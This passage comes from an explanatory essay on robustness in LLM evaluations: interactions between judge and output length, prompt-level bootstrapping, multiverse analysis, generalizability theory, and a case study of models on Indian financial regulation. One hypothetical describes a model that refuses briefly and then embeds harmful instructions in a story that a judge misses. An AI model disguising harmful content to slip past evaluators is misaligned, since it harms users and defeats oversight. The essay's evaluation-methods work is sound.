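| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline output length | +6 | +5 |
| Longer output | +5 | −4 |

Changing only the length reduces the gap by 1 point, and so does changing only the judge. Changing both produces a gap of −4, which means A complies more often than B. A researcher who tested each change only separately would expect a gap of about +4 with both changes and would call the result robust.

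The interaction measures how much the effect of one choice depends on the other. With the baseline judge, a longer output changes the gap by 5 − 6 = −1. With the other judge, it changes the gap by −4 − 5 = −9. The difference between these effects is the interaction:

(−4 − 5) − (5 − 6) = −8

This could happen if A often refuses briefly and then writes a story that contains the instructions. At the baseline length, the output ends before the story begins, so neither judge can find anything harmful. At the longer length, the baseline judge misses the instructions because they are in a story, but the other judge recognises them as harmful. A's measured rate therefore rises only when both settings change.

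Averages can hide this pattern too. The longer output has an effect of −1 with one judge and −9 with the other, so the average of −5 describes neither effect well.

A crossed design, in which every option of one choice appears with every option of the others, reveals such interactions. With three options for each of three choices, changing one at a time from a baseline covers only 7 of the 27 specifications. Changing several features together, as in the comparison of two scoring prompts for evaluation awareness, makes their effects hard to separate. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) used a crossed design to study how the instructions given to judges affect their scores. Its statistical model of more than a million scores included a term for the interaction between judge and prompting strategy, because a strategy that raises one judge's scores may not raise another's.

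### Resampling by prompt

An interaction combines four measured gaps, so it can be very noisy. With rates of 12% and 18% on 500 prompts, each gap has a standard error of about 2.3 points if the two models' results are independent. If the errors in the four gaps were also independent, the interaction's standard error would be twice as large, and the 95% interval around an estimate of −8 points would run from about −17 to +1.

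Scoring the same saved outputs makes the estimate much more precise. For each prompt, researchers can subtract A's label from B's under each of the four specifications, calculate the interaction from those four differences, and average it over the prompts. Suppose the interaction is −1 for 10% of prompts, +1 for 2% and zero for the rest. The average is still −8 points, but the standard error falls to 1.5 points, and the interval runs from about −11 to −5.

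Bootstrapping extends this to the whole check. Researchers draw 500 prompts at random from the original 500, with repeats allowed, and keep all the scores for each prompt together. They recalculate every gap and interaction, then repeat the process perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each quantity. Resampling the 27,000 judgements individually would wrongly treat the 27 judgements of each output as independent, which could make the intervals for averages over all specifications about five times too narrow.

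Prompts may also be related to one another. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, drawn from only 34 documents. When Pall resampled questions individually, 36 of the 66 differences between pairs of models were significant at the 5% level. Some questions compared passages from two documents, so he then joined documents that shared a question, which gave 27 groups, and resampled whole groups. Eight pairs lost significance and one gained it, leaving 29 significant pairs. A safety dataset with ten rewordings of each request also needs to be resampled in groups, with all ten rewordings kept together.

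These intervals show how much the results might change with different prompts of the same kind. They don't cover evaluators or output limits that the researchers left out.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Researchers in psychology and the social sciences have faced the same problem for much longer, because they often have several reasonable ways to clean and analyse their data. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed running the analysis on every dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce. Their method is meant to show how stable a result is and which choices it depends on.

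Steegen and colleagues tested it on a published study of women's fertility, relationship status and religiosity. In the first of its two samples, the study had reported that the link between fertility and religiosity depended on whether a woman was single (p = 0.012). Steegen and colleagues listed five ways to define high and low fertility, two ways to estimate the start of the next menstrual cycle, three ways to classify relationships, and six combinations of exclusion rules. Where possible, they took these options from the original researchers' publications. The options gave 180 combinations, and they removed 60 that mixed two incompatible measures of cycle length.

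The published effect was significant in only 7 of the remaining 120 combinations, or about 6%. This is close to the 5% expected on average if there were no effect. The original p-value was calculated correctly for one dataset, but it did not show how unusual that dataset was.

Specification curve analysis presents the results of such a check in a single plot and tests them jointly. Simonsohn and colleagues set out the method in 2020, and Linde and colleagues quote its three steps: identifying the justified, valid and non-redundant specifications; plotting the results so that readers can see which decisions matter; and testing all the specifications jointly. Gao and Xiao use the standard layout, in which the upper part of the plot shows every estimate in order of size, with its interval, and marks below each estimate show the options that produced it.

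In the A and B example, the plot would show 27 gaps from lowest to highest. If every negative gap had marks for both the longest prefix and the same judge, readers could spot the interaction immediately. If the negative gaps had no option in common, that would suggest noise or a more complicated pattern.

For the joint test, researchers could swap the labels A and B on a random half of the prompts, keep each prompt's 27 pairs of scores together, and recalculate the median gap. Repeating this many times shows how large the median gap would be if the model names made no difference. A small p-value would be evidence that the models differ, but not that B has the higher rate under every specification. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman raise a similar concern about the overall p-value of a specification curve in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, because the hypothesis it tests may not match the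 conclusion readers draw.

### Why agreement is not a probability

Suppose B has the higher rate in 18 of the 27 specifications. That share depends on which options the researchers listed, and there is no reason to assume they are equally likely to be right, so the result doesn't mean there is a 67% chance that B really does comply more often. Rohrer and colleagues discuss this error as the "illusion of probability".

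For example, two similar judges might put B ahead in all 18 of their specifications, while a trained classifier puts A ahead in all nine of its own. If the researchers add two more versions of one of the judges, with the same results, B's lead grows from 18 of 27 specifications (67%) to 36 of 45 (80%), but the new judges have provided almost no new evidence. If human labels then show that the classifier is accurate and that all the judges miss the same kind of harmful answer, the 20% of specifications that put A ahead are the correct ones.

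Rohrer and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to treat every result from a justified specification as possible, even if it occurs only once. In the example, we would then conclude that the order of A and B depends on the evaluator. This standard is cautious, and one badly chosen option can make any result look fragile, so the options have to be chosen carefully.

Some variation occurs because the specifications answer different questions. For example, a model may begin to comply within 128 tokens but never provide a complete set of instructions, so a check for each can give different results without any measurement error. Rohrer and colleagues describe a large multiverse analysis in political science that appeared to show very unstable results. A critic reanalysed the data and found that most of the variation came from statistical models that were no longer justified once the research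 question was precise. Researchers should therefore run a separate check for each question.

Careful researchers may disagree about what belongs on the list. Rohrer and colleagues describe two specification curve analyses of the same data on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One team concluded that any link was small. Another questioned some of that team's choices, ran its own analysis with a focus on girls and social media, and found a substantial negative link.

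The share also depends on what counts as agreement. Gao and Xiao applied their procedure to ten published business and economics studies. For one of them, 95% of valid specifications gave an effect in the published direction, but only 3% were also statistically significant. Reporting either percentage alone would be misleading. For a compliance study, the smallest and largest gaps, with their intervals and the options that produced them, are more useful than the share.

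### Which source of variation matters most

Researchers can also use the results of a large check to plan the next one, usually with generalizability theory. The theory comes from educational testing, where an essay's score depends on the student, the task and the examiner. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes how the method first divides the variance in scores among sources such as raters, tasks and occasions, then predicts how reliable other designs would be.

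*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies this theory to comparisons between AI systems. It writes each score as an overall mean plus effects of the system, the prompt and the judge, effects of their combinations, and variation between runs. A judge's general severity cancels out when the same judge scores both systems. The system-by-judge effect, a judge's tendency to favour particular systems, does not cancel. In standard generalizability theory, the error variance of the difference between two systems is:

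2 × [*V*ₛₚ/*n* + *V*ₛⱼ/*k* + *V*ₛₚⱼ/(*nk*) + *V*ᵣ/(*nkr*)]

The check uses *n* prompts, *k* judges and *r* runs. *V*ₛₚ is the variance of the system-by-prompt effect, *V*ₛⱼ is the variance of the system-by-judge effect, *V*ₛₚⱼ is the variance of the three-way effect, and *V*ᵣ is the variance between runs. Adding prompts does not reduce the system-by-judge term.

Suppose the four variances are 1,600, 9, 400 and 200, in squared percentage points.

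| Design, one run | Standard error of the difference |
| --- | --- |
| 500 prompts, 1 judge | 5.2 points |
| 5,000 prompts, 1 judge | 4.3 points |
| 500 prompts, 3 judges | 3.6 points |

Adding two judges improves the estimate more than using ten times as many prompts, and it needs no new generations. With one run, researchers can't tell the three-way effect from ordinary variation between runs, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs.

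In Messing's applications, the choice of judge was most often the largest source of variance, while temperature and further repeats mattered much less. He recommends starting with a small crossed pilot that includes a broad set of plausible judges. The analysis also needs to include interactions, a point *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) makes about prompt wording. A change in wording that raises some models' scores and lowers others' may leave the average unchanged, so a small average effect does not show that wording is unimportant.

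The formula treats the judges as a random sample from a larger set. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) makes the same assumption about its seven AI raters and its writing tasks. The assumption is harder to defend for three hand-picked evaluators, and three are too few to estimate a variance well. It also makes little sense for output limits or thresholds, because hardly anyone wants to know the average result over limits of 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens. It is better to report results for each limit and threshold separately.

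### Twelve models on Indian financial regulation

Pall's study shows how the effects of scoring rules and truncation can be confused. Its questions test whether models can interpret rules, do calculations, put events in order and detect contradictions. Pall scored the same saved answers in three ways. The strict rule compared each answer with a reference answer by matching words and numbers. The judge, a small model called phi4-mini, assessed whether the answer was correct in substance. The combined rule accepted an answer if either the strict rule or the judge did. The 62 contradiction questions had yes/no answers, so he used the strict rule for them in all three scorings.

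DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B moved further than any other model between the strict and combined rules:

| Scoring rule | Its accuracy | Its rank among 12 models | Range across all models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 75.1% | last | 75.1% to 89.7% |
| Judge only | 92.4% | tied for 7th | 87.2% to 94.8% |
| Strict or judge | 98.0% | tied for 1st | 94.1% to 98.0% |

The combined rule can only raise a score, because the judge can accept an answer that failed the strict rule but can't reject one that passed. The judge accepted 93 of this model's 99 answers that failed the strict rule. The judge-only result is lower than the combined result because the judge also rejected some answers that had passed. Only 16 correct answers separate the best model from the worst under the combined rule, so first place is less impressive than it sounds.

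Truncation could have caused this pattern. The software saved only the first 200, 300 or 500 characters of each response, depending on the model, and 13.4% of the saved responses outside the contradiction task were exactly as long as their cap. If the missing text contained the answer, the strict rule would have failed the response, while the judge might have accepted the remaining reasoning.

Pall therefore repeated the comparison on the 190 of 344 questions for which every model's saved answer was below its cap. DeepSeek's model was still last under the strict rule, at 70.0%, and tied with four others for first under the combined rule, at 98.4%. Its scores on all 344 questions work out to nearly the same values, 71.2% and 98.3%. So cut-off log entries can't explain the pattern, at least on those 190 questions.

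A short saved answer could still have been truncated during generation. The output limits ranged from 200 to 2,048 tokens, one model had no explicit limit, and the software did not record why each output stopped. A saved answer of fewer than 500 characters is well below those limits, so the visible text alone probably didn't reach one. But hidden reasoning may have used up the tokens first, leaving a short or empty answer.

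The result also depends on the judge being right. Pall had two judges check many of the failed answers, then reviewed the cases where they disagreed. Ten of these were answers from DeepSeek's model that phi4-mini had accepted, and he disagreed with seven of those verdicts. Disputed cases are harder than average, so this doesn't mean 70% of all 93 rescues were wrong. Still, seven answers are worth 1.7 points, which is a lot when all twelve models are within 3.9 points of one another.

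An earlier version of the software also shortened the questions, reference answers and model answers it sent to the judge. Pall removed these length limits and had the judge score the 449 affected cases again. The verdict changed in 52 of them, 19 times to correct and 33 times to incorrect.

A test of the judge's instructions gives another reason for caution. The main prompt accepted numbers within 1% of the reference, and Pall also tried 0.1% and an exact match. Scores were lower at 1% than with an exact match for 11 of the 12 models, with LLaMA-3.3-70B dropping from 94.3% to 88.7%. A judge that applied the tolerance consistently would have given equal or higher scores at 1%, because a looser tolerance can only turn wrong answers into right ones. The changed wording probably affected the scores in ways that had little to do with the tolerance.

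DeepSeek's model came last under the strict rule but second in a new run. Pall had 11 of the models answer again with a common limit of 512 tokens and saved the full text. DeepSeek's model rose from 75.1% to 85.7%, one correct answer behind the leader, while the other ten changed by at most 4.2 points. A longer limit can't explain the gain, because the limit for DeepSeek's model had fallen from 2,048 tokens to 512. Full logging may have contributed, but the company serving the model may also have changed how it ran. Several of the new answers were shorter and closer in form to the reference.

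The existing data could help separate these explanations. About 80% of this model's original answers outside the contradiction task were below the logging cap. If strict accuracy rose by a similar amount on those questions, logging can't be the main cause. Pall reports only strict scores for the new run, so it is also unclear how much the judge would still have raised this model's rank. Scoring the new answers with the judge would complete the crossed design.

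### What to publish

Readers can check most of these possibilities if the researchers publish a good record. A stop reason for each answer takes up almost no space, but Pall's original data don't include one, so nobody can tell from them which answers had reached their output limit.

| Item | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Output limit | the limit in tokens, and whether reasoning counts towards it |
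| Truncation rate | the rate for each model and condition, and how the analysis counted cut-off outputs |
| Stop reasons | for each output, whether it ended naturally, reached the limit, was blocked or failed |
| Judge | the exact version, full prompt, settings and any shortening of its input |
| Scale | the range, the direction and the anchors |
| Threshold | its value, its meaning in words, and when the researchers chose it |
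| Raw outputs | the full text, with the score from every specification |

Judges have output limits too. In *Agaram 2.5B*, the judge could write up to 8,000 tokens per call, but on 21 long conversations in two scoring passes, it used all 8,000 for reasoning and never gave a verdict. The developers rescored those conversations with a limit of 24,000 tokens. Dropping them would have removed some of the longest conversations from the results. Linde and colleagues recommend reporting failed combinations for a similar reason, since published papers usually leave them out.

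If the raw outputs contain dangerous instructions, researchers can publish the scores and stop reasons but share the text only with people who need to check it.

### Questions for reading a claim of robustness

A sentence such as "results were similar with other judges and settings" can mean anything from one extra run to a test of every combination of judge and setting, so readers should ask which combinations were tested.

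The value of the check depends partly on whether the alternatives are independent. Two versions of one judge, or two evaluators that use the same list of refusal phrases, are likely to make the same mistakes. Applying twenty-seven specifications to one set of answers is a good test of the scoring, but it can't show what would happen if the models answered again. In Pall's study, one new set of answers moved a model from last place to second under the same scoring rule.

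A check can test the level of the scores or only the ranking of the models. On the military planning benchmark, three judges ranked the models in much the same order, but two of them were more lenient than the third. That supports a claim about which models did best, but not a claim that a model met 50% of the requirements. If a decision depends on a fixed level, such as a maximum compliance rate of 5%, readers need to see the rate under every specification to know whether any exceeds the limit.

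Comparing a shift in scores with the variation between identical runs, as in the study of hard mathematics prompts, helps show whether the shift is more than noise. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran four reasoning models twice with the same settings, and scores on three benchmarks differed by 0.0 to 1.4 points. Changing the order of the options in multiple-choice questions, or the position of the correct one, mostly moved scores by more than 5 points, so noise is an unlikely explanation. Changing how the software divided the model among processors moved scores by less than 2 points, which is much harder to distinguish from noise. A single repeat gives only a rough estimate of the noise, because two runs can match by luck.

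Judges also need repeat runs, even at a temperature of zero. The judge in *Agaram 2.5B* scored the same 100 replies four times and found 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. If a second judge had found 50, a researcher with only the first pass might have reported a 7-point effect of changing the judge, even though the first judge's own counts varied by 11 points. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* compared judges without repeating the scoring with the same judge, so it is unclear how many of the 5.5% of verdicts that differed would also have changed if the same judge had been rerun.
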